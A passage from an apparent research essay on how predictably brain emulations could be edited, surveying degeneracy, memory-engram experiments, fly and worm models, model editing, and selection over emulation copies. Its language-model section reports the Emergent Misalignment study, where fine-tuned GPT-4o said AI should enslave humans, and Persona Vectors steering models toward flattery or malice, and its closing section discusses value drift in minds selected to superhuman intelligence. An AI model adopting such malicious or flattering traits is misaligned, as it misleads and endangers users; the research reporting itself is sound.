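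Another remedy is to keep every set of parameters that fits the data instead of choosing one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a way to do this and applies it to a 31-parameter model of the crab circuit. An editor could try a change on many of the sets and trust the result only if it is similar across them. In the worked example, if inhibition could be anywhere from 2 to 20, halving it would give an output between 11 and 20, whereas adding 3 units of excitation would always give 13. The editor would therefore know to avoid halving inhibition, even without knowing the cell's true settings.

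### Cells that undo a change

Living cells also react to being changed. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) cites recent work indicating that neurons hold their excitation near a target level by adjusting their ion channels and synapses. This homeostatic compensation can hide the effect of a mutation, for instance, because a cell that makes too much of one channel may make more or less of another. It also helps explain degeneracy, since each animal can reach a working rhythm through different adjustments.

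Compensation can restore a whole circuit's function. Neuromodulators normally help maintain the crab's rhythm. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the circuit regained its activity and robustness after a long period without neuromodulators.

Suppose the cell in the worked example adjusts its excitation until its output returns to 10. If someone halves the inhibition in model B, the output jumps to 20, and the cell then lowers its excitation from 30 to 20. This brings the output back to 10, so the edit seems to have worn off. If the editor then restores the original inhibition, the output is 20 − 20 = 0 and the cell falls silent, somewhat as people can suffer withdrawal when they suddenly stop taking a drug. In model A, the output would change only slightly at each step. It would rise to 11, return to 10, and then fall to 9 when the inhibition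 was restored.

An emulation that leaves out the brain's slow compensation for changes would respond to a simulated drug correctly for the first few minutes but wrongly after a week. Including compensation would require update rules for these slow processes, and scans do not record those rules. An operator could switch compensation off so that an edit would last, but then the side effects it normally cancels would remain.

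### The same behaviour but different learning

Two networks can also behave identically until they start to learn. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two simplified artificial networks with identical activity and output. Adding noise to the input revealed no difference between them. But when both began training on the same task, one stopped improving for a while and the other did not. In networks of this kind, four numbers calculated from the connection strengths determine everything the network currently does. Six others don't affect its current behavior but influence how it learns.

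Two networks that give the same outputs can learn at different speeds. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two connection strengths, w₁ and then w₂. Strengths of 2 and 2 give the same output as strengths of 8 and 0.5. Under the standard training method, each strength changes in proportion to the other, so the product w₁w₂ changes in proportion to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 8 for the first network and 64.25 for the second, so the second initially learns about eight times as fast.

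Ger and Barak also found that noise in the training signal made the hidden numbers drift while the network's performance stayed nearly the same. Brains probably learn by other rules, so nobody knows how large these effects would be in an emulation. But a copy could pass every test of memory and skill on its first day and still respond wrongly to teaching. Accurate measurements of synaptic strength would help, because in these networks the hidden numbers depend only on the connections.

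### Why an edit may work on one person and fail on another

An emulation tuned to match someone's normal behaviour may still respond to a change differently from the person's own brain. This matters less to an operator who only wants a changed emulation, since they can make the edit and see what happens. It matters more when the operator relies on evidence from living brains, such as drug trials, or when doctors use an emulation to choose a treatment for a living patient.

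Even an edit tested thoroughly on one emulation may fail on the next. If models A and B stood for two accurately copied people, halving inhibition would act as a mild stimulant for one and an overdose for the other. Adjusting the dose might solve that problem, but not if the two people needed changes in opposite directions. An editor who knew only how both people normally behaved could not tell which case applied.

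Fixed changes to ion channels are unreliable in circuits whose channels vary, because neurons that fire alike respond differently to the same change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around this problem in a simulated circuit that controls four legs. The team made 200 versions of the circuit, with ion channels that varied up to fivefold, and tried to switch each one from a gallop to a trot. They used a controller that reads a neuron's current state and adjusts some of its channels until the neuron fires in the required way. It made the switch reliably in all 200 versions without altering the wiring.

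Such a controller would suit emulations, since an operator can read every channel in every cell. An edit would then specify a result, and the controller would work out the change each brain needs. But Fyon and colleagues could do this only because earlier research had shown how to reduce a neuron's seven types of channel to three numbers that predict how it will fire. Nobody has a comparable set of numbers for loyalty or working memory. The circuit also needed suitable wiring. When the team used one controlling neuron for each gait instead of two, no stable gait appeared.

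### Low-fidelity emulations

Some researchers have proposed the opposite approach, "lo-fi" (low-fidelity) emulations that would leave out much of the brain's detail. Whether these would be easier to edit depends on how people make them.

Some proposals rely on training. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a project called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, which would film a mouse, train a network to imitate it, and then compare the network's reactions to new tasks with those of the real mouse at the age of two. The project's members, who included the commenter who suggested this approach to Byrnes, put the cost at around $10 million. Mitelut, in *Lo-fi approaches for uploading*, proposes to combine weeks of recorded behaviour with brain recordings, and to use a kind of Turing test to judge whether the model reproduces the animal's natural behaviour.

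Such a model might be inexpensive and convincing, but degeneracy makes it a poor candidate for editing. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that artificial networks trained on the same task developed different internal structures depending on their starting values. Two networks trained on the same mouse might therefore need different edits. A test of natural behaviour would not reveal this, because it only checks what the unedited model does. Access to every connection would not solve the problem either, just as it does not explain other trained networks. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* recommends that researchers first develop their tools on toy models simple enough to understand, because it is hard to tell whether the tools give real insight into a large model such as Centaur, which predicts human choices.

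Other proposals start from parts that the designers understand. *Synthetic Neuroscience* calls for simplified models that behave like real animals, and rejects exact copying. In the worked example, a designer could replace excitation and inhibition with a single number, the drive, and set it to 10. Raising the drive to 12 would always give an output of 12, with no second setting to get wrong. But nobody could use this model to test a drug that acts on inhibition, because the model has no inhibition.

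The reverse-engineered emulation that Byrnes describes would bring a similar gain. Engineers could also rewrite its learning procedures to run efficiently. Byrnes guesses that further changes, such as leaving out the sense of smell, would improve efficiency less than tenfold.

A generic emulation might also be easier to edit than a copy of one person. At the Foresight workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed growing a standard "blueprint" brain in software from a single cell, by modelling how real brains develop, and then adjusting it to match individuals. If many emulations shared the same blueprint, an edit to a shared part would have a better chance of working on all of them. The blueprint would have no childhood memories that an edit could damage, but it would be no use to a customer who wanted to keep such memories and change something else.

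Building the blueprint by averaging data from many people could go wrong. Marder describes 164 model neurons that each fired one spike per burst, although their channels differed widely. A model neuron built from their average settings fired three. Averaging is harmless in the worked example because the pairs of values that give 10 lie on a straight line, and so does their average. In realistic neurons, the combinations that work can lie on a curve, and their average may not lie on it.

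In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, the independent researcher Gwern suggests a mixed approach in which trained networks stand in for the parts of the brain. Each part could have its own network, or a single network could be given a label for each region. Modellers would train the parts on data from many people, then adapt the whole to one person by scanning only the regions that differ most between individuals. Gwern believes people's brains are similar enough that this might need little scanning. Modellers could replace parts with more realistic ones as scans improved. An editor could also exchange whole parts, but wouldn't necessarily understand what happened inside them, nor would anyone else. Neighbouring parts that had adapted to the old part might also not work with the new one.

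### Four combinations of fidelity and ease of editing

Fidelity and ease of editing can therefore combine in four ways.

| | Easy to edit predictably | Hard to edit predictably |
|---|---|---|
| **High fidelity** | an accurate scan combined with reverse-engineered parts and experiments on how they respond to change | an accurate scan run with accurate update rules that nobody understands at a higher level, as Hanson expects |
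| **Low fidelity** | a simplified or generic brain made from a few parts that its designers understand | a network trained to imitate behaviour, or a poor scan tuned until its normal activity looks right |

Each of these would be easier to edit in some respects than in others. For example, a trained imitation might have one setting that works well even if nobody understands the rest.

People might also deliberately make a faithful copy that is hard to edit, even though its maker understood it. Byrnes would prefer an unalterable emulation for safety, and one commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a way to get one. An advanced AI could reverse-engineer the brain, scramble the resulting software so that nobody could follow it, and then be deleted. Another commenter doubts that most random changes would break such an emulation. If they wouldn't, people could still find useful changes by trial and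 error.

The first human emulations seem most likely to be low-fidelity and hard to edit at first. Their makers would have incomplete scans and few experiments on living human neurons, and would be under pressure to adjust whatever they could until the emulation talked and behaved normally. Better scans would make the emulation a closer copy, but to make its response to edits more predictable, the makers would also need to know how real brains respond to changes.

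## What targeted changes have done in real brains, brain models and artificial networks

Experimenters have changed chosen cells and connections in living animals, brain models, a simulated computer chip and large language models. These experiments give some idea of how often people can predict the effect of a change, and how much it helps to be able to read and write every part of a system, though none of the systems is a human emulation.

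### A false memory in mice

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box where nothing bad had happened to them. They worked mainly in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where remembering any one place involves a small group of cells.

The method relies on a gene called c-fos, which switches on in neurons that have just been very active. The team used mice and a virus engineered so that any cell that switched on c-fos also made a channel that lets light trigger the cell. The drug doxycycline, mixed into the food, blocks this labelling. The experiment then had four steps:

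1. The team took the mice off the drug and let them explore box A, which labelled the cells that were active there.
2. They put the mice back on the drug so that no more cells would be labelled.
3. The next day they gave the mice foot shocks in a different box, B, while shining light on the labelled cells.
4. On later days they put the mice in box A or in a third box, C, and measured how much they froze, which is what frightened mice do.

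The mice froze more in box A, but not in box C, than control mice whose labelled cells did not respond to light. When the team shone the light in a fourth box, the mice froze about 25% of the time. A separate group of mice avoided a chamber after the team had labelled the cells active there and paired their activation with shocks.

Ramirez and colleagues didn't need to work out how the dentate gyrus represents a box, because they could mark whichever cells were active while a mouse was in it. They only needed to know that cells active in a place help the mouse remember it, and that making those cells fire again brings back enough of the memory for the mouse to associate it with a shock. Making all the marked cells fire at once doesn't reproduce the order in which they originally fired, though.

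That may be why the same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The team suspects that memories there depend more on the timing of spikes, which a flash of light does not reproduce. The groups of cells for two boxes also overlapped by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. An earlier team labelled active cells throughout the forebrain and reactivated them for much longer with a drug. Their mice showed no extra fear in either box alone, but did when the experimenters combined the two, as if the boxes had merged into one memory.

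The successful edit also had a side effect. Mice that received the light during the shocks were less afraid of box B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that did not.

An emulation's operator could ask the emulation to think about a car crash and log every cell that fired, without needing a virus or a special breed. The operator would then have a list of cells, but no way to compose memories. Ramirez and colleagues attached fear to a memory the mouse already had, and could not have used their method to make it remember a box it had never seen.

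### Switching a memory off and on in rats

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) changed the strength of synapses instead of making cells fire. Long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting weakening of synapses, and long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting strengthening.

Rats usually learn to fear a tone if a shock follows it. In one experiment, researchers replaced the tone with light that directly stimulated the fibres carrying sound signals to the amygdala, a region essential for this kind of learning. After the light was paired with shocks, the rats pressed a lever for rewards much less often whenever it came on. The researchers then gave 900 flashes at one per second to weaken those fibres' synapses, and a day later the light no longer had this effect. Five bursts of 100 flashes, at 100 per second, brought the fear back. The researchers then removed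 and restored the fear a second time in the same 12 rats.

The changes to the synapses were probably modest. In separate recordings from anaesthetised rats, the weakening procedure reduced the response in the amygdala to 82% of its starting level, and the strengthening procedure raised it to 118%.

Strengthening the synapses did not create a fear in rats that had never had the shocks. Conditioning must therefore leave something that the weakening procedure doesn't erase and general strengthening can't supply. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that the shock may affect a particular subset of synapses or cause other changes as well. One candidate is how readily a neuron fires, which also changes with learning, according to the 2024 review *Neural ensembles*. An editor who tried to install a memory by adjusting only synaptic strengths might leave out part of it.

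Rats can also lose a fear through extinction, in which the experimenter presents the signal many times without a shock. The strengthening procedure did not restore a fear lost this way. Two rats could therefore be equally calm at the signal but respond differently to the same edit, depending on how each had lost its fear.

The method can be fairly specific. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* describes mice that had learned to fear both a tone and the box where they heard it. It reports that weakening the synapses a day after training reduced their fear of the tone for up to 14 days but did not affect their fear of the box.

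The experimenters could predict these effects largely because they had chosen in advance which synapses would carry the signal, which no one does when an ordinary memory forms. Ordinary memories also involve many parts of the brain at once, as *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* shows. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) Reactivating the cells with 20 flashes per second works well in the dentate gyrus, but 4 per second works better in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex, so an editor would need settings for each region. Most of what researchers know comes from frightened animals, and according to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review from March 2026, the field's main principles come almost entirely from research on unpleasant memories.

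### Drugs and electrodes in patients

Doctors make much cruder changes to human brains, and the results vary widely. In STAR*D, an American trial, nearly 2,900 outpatients with depression took the antidepressant citalopram, and only about 30% recovered fully. Some of those patients would have recovered without the drug, and others might have needed more time, so this doesn't show that the drug suits some brains and not others. Munkholm and colleagues (2020) found that symptom scores vary about as much among patients on antidepressants as among patients on placebos. That would be surprising if the drugs helped some people enormously and others not at all.

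Some of the variation between patients also comes from outside the brain. People's livers break down many psychiatric drugs at very different speeds, so the same pill can produce very different concentrations in the blood. An operator who simulated a drug at its receptors could set the same dose for every emulation. The remaining variation would come from differences between brains, which are hard to isolate in patients.

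Deep brain stimulation delivers current through electrodes implanted in a chosen brain region. For suitable patients with Parkinson's disease it reliably reduces tremor and stiffness, although clinicians may spend months adjusting the settings for each person. Results for depression have been less predictable. Small early studies of stimulation near the subcallosal cingulate, a region involved in mood, looked very promising. In the later BROADEN trial, 90 patients received electrodes, but only 60 had them switched on for the first six months. At the end of that period, 20% of those 60 had responded, compared with 17% of the others. About half of the patients had responded after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation and knew it, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement the current caused.

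The same stimulation can even affect one person differently at different times. Scangos and colleagues (2021) tested many sites in a single patient with depression over ten days. Stimulating one site calmed the patient when arousal was high, but caused drowsiness when arousal was already low. An operator could test an edit to an emulation from a single saved state, but the edited emulation would later enter many other states, so the operator would need to test the edit in those too.

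### Switching neurons on and off in a model fly

The Berkeley fly model allows a more exact comparison, because experimenters can make the same change in the model and in a living fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* reports that 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with the experiments.

For 106 of the predictions, the team switched on one type of cell at a time in the model, at 50 spikes a second, and noted whether the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. They then used light to switch on the same cells in living flies.

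| | Living flies extended the proboscis | Living flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model's motor neuron fired | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model's motor neuron stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right in 101 of 106 predictions, but most cells have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right 92 times. More impressively, 10 of the 11 cell types that the model predicted would move the proboscis did so. Outside this screen, the model was right 84% of the time, or in about 49 of 58 predictions.

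Some of those predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was very strong, and both results held in living flies. Another prediction concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated the cell, though someone reading the wiring map might expect both groups to activate it. Recordings from flies confirmed the model's result. The model suggests that three inhibitory cells block the other group, but the team had not yet tested this in flies.

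These results depended on the strengths of the connections. Sugar activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the correct strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

Most of the errors in the screen came from cells the model represents badly. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so switching on an inhibitory cell alone has no effect. The model therefore missed the effect of a cell called Phantom, which triggers feeding in a living fly, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory cell that normally suppresses feeding. It also missed the effect of a cell called Usnea, which seems to work through a neuropeptide, a type of chemical the model leaves out. An editor who knows what a model omits therefore has some idea of which edits to distrust.

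Silencing a single neuron usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, because a strong signal could reach the motor neuron by other routes. An operator who tested an edit only under strong stimulation might wrongly think it harmless.

These results are encouraging for local changes with quick effects. The circuit from taste to proboscis is short and mostly innate, and it produces a simple movement. None of the tests changed what a fly had learned, and the team warns that the model's absolute firing rates are probably inaccurate.

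Other fly models show that people could easily get a desired result without learning anything about flies. In the hybrid that Tuthill and colleagues made from a worm's wiring and a fly's body, all the learning took place in the trained translator, and a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. Silencing one of the worm network's simulated neurons might well make the fly stumble, but wouldn't show what that neuron does in a worm. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network that keeps the connections of a fly's brain but allows training to set a number for each one. It learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45. Training can therefore give a brain's wiring a new ability without anyone understanding how, but it overwrites the settings that the old abilities depend on.

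The conclusions people draw from a trained model can also depend on how they test it. *FlyHack* (2026) examines this in the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues by varying the intervention, how the circuit is represented and which trained copy of the model is used. It cautions that comparisons with other kinds of network do not isolate the effect of the wiring, because the networks also differ in their time constants, training and readout.

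### Worm models and the value of interventions

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm *C. elegans*, represents each cell in much more detail than the fly model does. It simulates 136 neurons with branches and 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Its makers checked individual cells against electrical recordings from five representative neurons and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, removing the neurons' fine branches, the chemical synapses or the electrical synapses from the adjusted model disrupted activity across the whole network and impaired forward movement.

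Those tests show that the model uses all three features. But almost any network works worse after losing a whole class of connections, so the result is little evidence of what a finer edit would do. The makers also chose the synapses' properties by fitting them to normal activity, and other values might have fit equally well. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes the behaviour of this model and its predecessor OpenWorm as limited and often inaccurate.

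Researchers have since built worm models that allow more specific changes. The model in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) lets users alter any module in place, such as the senses that track body position, and see how the worm's movement changes. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only about 15 neurons that control crawling, with input from more than 100 others. The model reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between forward and backward movement, and researchers used it to separate the effects of chemical and electrical synapses.

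Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton has produced stronger evidence about interventions, described in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. The team stimulated head neurons one at a time in 113 genetically identical worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering about two-thirds of possible pairs. A model based on the wiring did not reproduce the results. Some neurons responded although no synapses linked them to the stimulated cell, probably because neuropeptides carried the signal.

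The laboratory later trained a model on part of the stimulation data, restricting it to connections that exist in the worm, and tested it on the rest. It did much better than the earlier attempt, even for pairs of neurons with no direct synapse. When the researchers scrambled the wiring map or removed the restriction, the model predicted poorly. The wiring map therefore improved predictions, but only once the model had also been trained on how the network responds to stimulation.

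This suggests that a model trained on a limited set of interventions can predict many others, which would help with human emulations. But nobody can stimulate the neurons of a living person one by one. The worm data are also averages, and even genetically identical worms respond differently to the same stimulation. Leifer's team does not yet know why.

### New stimuli for the mouse's visual cortex

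Researchers have tested models of the mouse visual cortex mainly by changing the visual input rather than the models themselves. In 2025, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* described an artificial network trained on recordings from mice watching natural videos. The network also predicted neurons' responses to static images and noise patterns, which it had not been trained on. The team could then fit the model's shared core to a new mouse with little additional data, and the result was better than a model trained on that mouse alone.

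Researchers now use such "digital twins" for experiments that would take too long to run on a living animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in November 2026, screened more than a million images for each simulated neuron to find those that excite or suppress it most. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions rest on the model, though earlier teams had shown images chosen this way to living mice and found that they had the intended effect. Another study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, uses a twin for a dataset of more than 75,000 neurons. This twin generalised to drifting stripes, directional noise and moving dots.

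*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the neurons in its twin model tend to respond to places closer to the centre of the screen than standard measurements suggest. The paper does not establish whether the model is biased or the standard method is too simple.

The twins match what each neuron does when the mouse sees something, but their internal units do not correspond to the mouse's own circuit. A model that predicts responses to new pictures may therefore still be wrong about the effects of removing a cell. The twins are good evidence that an operator could predict some effects of a new experience, which is closer to teaching than to editing.

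### What full access has achieved in machines

Jonas and Kording's games chip is a useful extreme case because they could read every wire and remove any transistor. Their recordings were as misleading as the apparent "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording could get the exact result of each removal only by running the simulator, and the results did not show them how to make the chip do anything new.

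Language models resemble brains in that they learned most of what they contain. They are the largest learned systems in which people can read and overwrite every number. Researchers have tried to change single facts in them, adjust traits such as flattery, and retrain them on narrow tasks.

To change a fact, many methods treat one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer is a grid of numbers W that turns a pattern k, standing for the subject, into a pattern v that carries facts about it. To make the subject k* give a new answer v*, an editor can replace W with

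W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) · k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

This gives exactly the right output for k*. The output for any other subject k also shifts, by the intended change multiplied by k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk*, which measures how much the two patterns overlap. The other subject receives 1% of the change if the overlap is 0.01 and 30% if it is 0.3. Ramirez and colleagues measured overlap between groups of cells, which is not quite the same, but the similarity may help explain why the dentate gyrus was easier to edit than CA1. Better methods, such as *AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), confine the change to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

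These edits look more reliable in standard tests than they are in use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The earlier figures were higher mainly because the tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied. When Yang and colleagues made edits one after another, the methods were failing badly by the 1,000th. Even a successful edit often leaves related facts unchanged. For example, after an edit to record that a footballer has changed clubs, the model may still name the old club's manager as the player's boss.

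Traits have been easier to shift in a chosen direction. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two mid-sized models answer the same questions both when told to show a trait and when told to avoid it, then took the average difference in internal activity. Adding this difference to a model's activity made the model more flattering, more malicious or more likely to invent facts, depending on the trait, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Like tagging cells in a mouse, the method requires knowing how to bring out the trait, but not how the system represents it. Subtracting a trait strongly also made the models worse at general knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared many such methods in *AxBench* and found that asking the model in words worked better than any of them.

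*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an unexpected side effect. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as intended. It also gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class. The broader change therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, as well as the skill they taught.

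Researchers at OpenAI later identified internal features that account for much of this effect, including one associated with morally dubious characters. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. Full access to the model helped them explain and repair the problem, but it didn't help them foresee it.

### Which changes were predictable

The table compares how much of each system people could read and change, and what they managed to predict.

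| System | What people can read | What they can change | Predicted well | Predicted badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice and rats | which cells in a region were active, and simple behaviour | the firing of labelled cells, or the strength of one set of inputs | fear of a chosen place or signal | effects on other memories, and results in other regions |
| Patients | symptoms, and signals near a few electrodes | drug dose, or current at a few points | relief of tremor | relief of depression |
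| Fly model | every simulated cell | any cell or connection | which cells trigger or block a reflex | effects of inhibitory cells and neuropeptides |
| Mouse vision models | the predicted response of each recorded neuron | the pictures shown | responses to new kinds of picture | little tested for changes to cells |
| Games chip | every wire | any transistor | almost nothing before running it | which parts a game needs |
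| Language models | every number | every number | the direction of a broad trait | related facts, and spread from narrow training |

More access to a system did not reliably lead to better predictions. Ramirez and colleagues could control only a small group of cells, yet they got the effect they wanted. Betley and colleagues were surprised by their result, even though the makers of the system they worked with can read every number in it.

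Targeted changes worked better when the cause lay close to the effect. The fly's taste neurons are only a few connections away from the muscle that the team watched, and Nabavi and colleagues changed the synapses through which their signal reached the amygdala. By contrast, a trait such as loyalty would influence thousands of decisions by different routes.

Experimenters also did well when they could use the system's own activity to find the target. They identified mouse neurons by which ones were active, and they found the direction for flattery in language models by asking the models to flatter. This approach could suit emulations, which would be able to recall a memory or enter a mood on request while an operator recorded every cell. It works less well for abilities that nobody can switch on and off, such as working memory capacity, which a person cannot double by trying.

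Side effects were harder to predict than main effects in nearly every case, partly because the researchers measured so little. For example, a mouse passed the test if it froze in the right box, whatever else had changed in its brain. Researchers have tested language models much more broadly and found more side effects. The small number of side effects seen in animals may therefore reflect narrow measurement as well as precise editing.

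### How a human brain differs

Fear learning is a favourable case for editing because it depends heavily on one well-studied region, happens in a few minutes, and relies on brain mechanisms that humans share in large part with mice. No experiment has shown that anyone could edit a human's political views or professional judgement in the same way, or that either depends on a compact set of cells that researchers could label.

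Language models are a poor guide in other respects. Signals pass through their layers in a fixed order, whereas brain regions constantly send signals back and forth. Engineers can also calculate how a small change to each number in a language model would affect a given answer, and they use this calculation to train the model. The calculation would be much harder in a detailed emulation with spiking neurons, because a spike either happens or does not, though approximate methods exist. Most of the editing studies also used models far smaller than the best current ones.

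The connection strengths in a language model normally stay fixed while people use it, so an edit remains until someone trains the model again. In a brain, the edited synapses would keep changing with experience, and slower processes might compensate for the edit.

A brain tolerates damage better than the chip does. Removing a single transistor often stopped every game from loading, while people lose individual neurons throughout life without noticing. A small mistake in editing an emulation would therefore be much less likely to stop it from working, but also easier to miss.

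## Engineering emulations by trial, copying and selection

An operator who cannot predict an edit's effect can still try it and keep it if it helps. Breeders improved wheat and dogs this way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Emulations would suit the method better than any plant or animal, because an operator could copy an adult mind exactly and start every trial from the same moment.

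### How the search would work

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Save an emulation when it is rested and healthy.
2. Make many copies and change each one differently.
3. Give the changed copies, and some unchanged ones, the same test.
4. Keep the changed copy with the best score, provided that it beats the unchanged ones.
5. Save that copy and start again from it.

Hanson described a crude version of this method in 1994, using simulated drugs. Starting from identical copies is a large advantage over an ordinary drug trial, where patients differ in age, history and mood, and these differences can hide the drug's effect. Copies from one saved state differ only in the edit and in any random noise the emulation includes.

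In 2010 Shulman extended this idea to successive generations of copies. Experimenters would teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free up computers. They would use the same process to test changes to the brain itself that imitate drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. Because Shulman expects most of these changes to do harm, the search is practical only if experimenters can delete failures and reuse the hardware. That gives an advantage to what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the sake of shared aims.

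In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon agrees with Hanson that the brain looks like "spaghetti code". But Salamon argues that evolution improved brains by trying variations, so people could do the same and copy whatever worked. Evolution had far more time, though, and simulating every neuron involved in a billion years of it within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, according to *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016). An emulation would start from a brain that already works, which should shorten the search greatly, though nobody knows by how much.

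### How much the best copy would gain

Suppose the effects of random changes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their average is μ, their spread (the standard deviation) is σ, and r is the correlation between the test score and the benefit that the experimenter really wants. If the experimenter tries n changes and keeps the top scorer, the expected gain is

gain = μ + r · σ · Eₙ

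where Eₙ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n draws usually exceeds the average. The table gives the gain in units of σ.

| Changes tried | Perfect test, average change neutral | Test correlates 0.5, average change neutral | Test correlates 0.5, average change harmful (μ = −2σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
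| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | +0.4 |

Going from 1,000 copies to a million takes a thousand times the work but raises the gain by only 50%. A better test helps more. A test with a correlation of 0.5 gives half the gain of a perfect test, so 1,000 copies with a perfect test yield a larger gain than a million with the weaker one.

In the last column, the top scorer among 1,000 changed copies is on average slightly worse than the original, and got its high score largely by luck. The experimenter can guard against this by retesting the winner before adopting it, and keeping the original if the winner does no better.

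If the test is poor only because luck affects the scores, repetition helps. Averaging k independent runs raises the correlation from r to

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

Testing each change ten times raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.88. An experimenter limited to 1,000 runs would do better to test 100 changes ten times each, for an expected gain of 2.2σ, than to test 1,000 changes once each, for 1.6σ. Both gains assume that the average change is neutral. Repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing.

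Nobody has measured the real distribution, and a bell curve may overstate the chance of large gains. If evolution has already tuned most settings close to their best values, changes will often cause large harms and almost never large gains, however many copies the experimenter tries.

### Whether repeated rounds could produce superhuman minds

Several small rounds of selection can achieve more than one large one. If the test is perfect and the average change does 2σ of harm, one round of 10,000 copies gains about 1.9σ. Ten rounds of 1,000 copies gain about 12σ, provided the changes add up and the spread stays the same. Alex Mennen argued in 2016 that repeated selection could raise emulations above human intelligence. The improved minds could then take over the search, and each generation might find the next improvement faster.

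One reader replied, drawing on Hanson, that anyone who could improve brains this way would probably understand intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch. Breeding is a counterexample, since breeders got results long before they had a theory. Mennen answered that brains are surprisingly resilient. People can function after losing a hemisphere, and electrical stimulation already seems to improve performance on some narrow tasks. Mennen also reported that Hanson, in conversation, did not seem very confident that the method would fail to raise intelligence, but doubted that it would change emulation society dramatically.

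The evidence from damaged brains shows that a brain can survive a large change, but a search needs changes that improve it. Resilience may even slow the search, because a brain that absorbs most changes with little effect has a small σ, which leaves the experimenter little to select from.

Whether the gains are superhuman also depends on the size of σ. The table gives gains in units of σ, the standard deviation of the edits' effects, which may be far smaller than the differences between people. Suppose σ is one IQ point, the average change is neutral and the test correlates 0.5 with real ability. Each round of 1,000 copies then adds 1.6 points, and a gain of 60 points takes 37 rounds. A gain that large would produce an extraordinary mind, but improvements may not continue at that rate, because breeders and engineers usually find the easy ones first.

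Mennen's main worry was that the winners' values would drift. Suppose edits that raise the test score tend very slightly to lower compassion, with a correlation of −0.2. By the same arithmetic, choosing the best of 1,000 then lowers compassion by about 0.65 standard deviations each round, measured against the spread in the edits' effects on compassion. After ten rounds the loss is 6.5 standard deviations, although no one selected for callousness. Even with no correlation, each winner would carry a random change in compassion, and ten of these would typically add up to a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations in either direction.

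To limit this, Mennen suggested leaving long gaps between rounds so the improved minds could work out how to make the search safer. Another option was to stop after modest gains and have the improved minds do research on safe AI. Either plan fails if a rival keeps going, so Mennen thought the technology would be safer under heavy regulation or a monopoly. A further problem is that the people most willing to run such a search on themselves would be those least troubled by risk and by large numbers of broken copies.

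Readers disagreed about how bad a drifted mind would be. One thought it would most likely still want company and power but have lost its compassion, which would be worse than extinction. Mennen distinguished between losing a goal and giving it somewhat less weight. A powerful mind that cares a little less about one of its goals may still satisfy nearly all of them.

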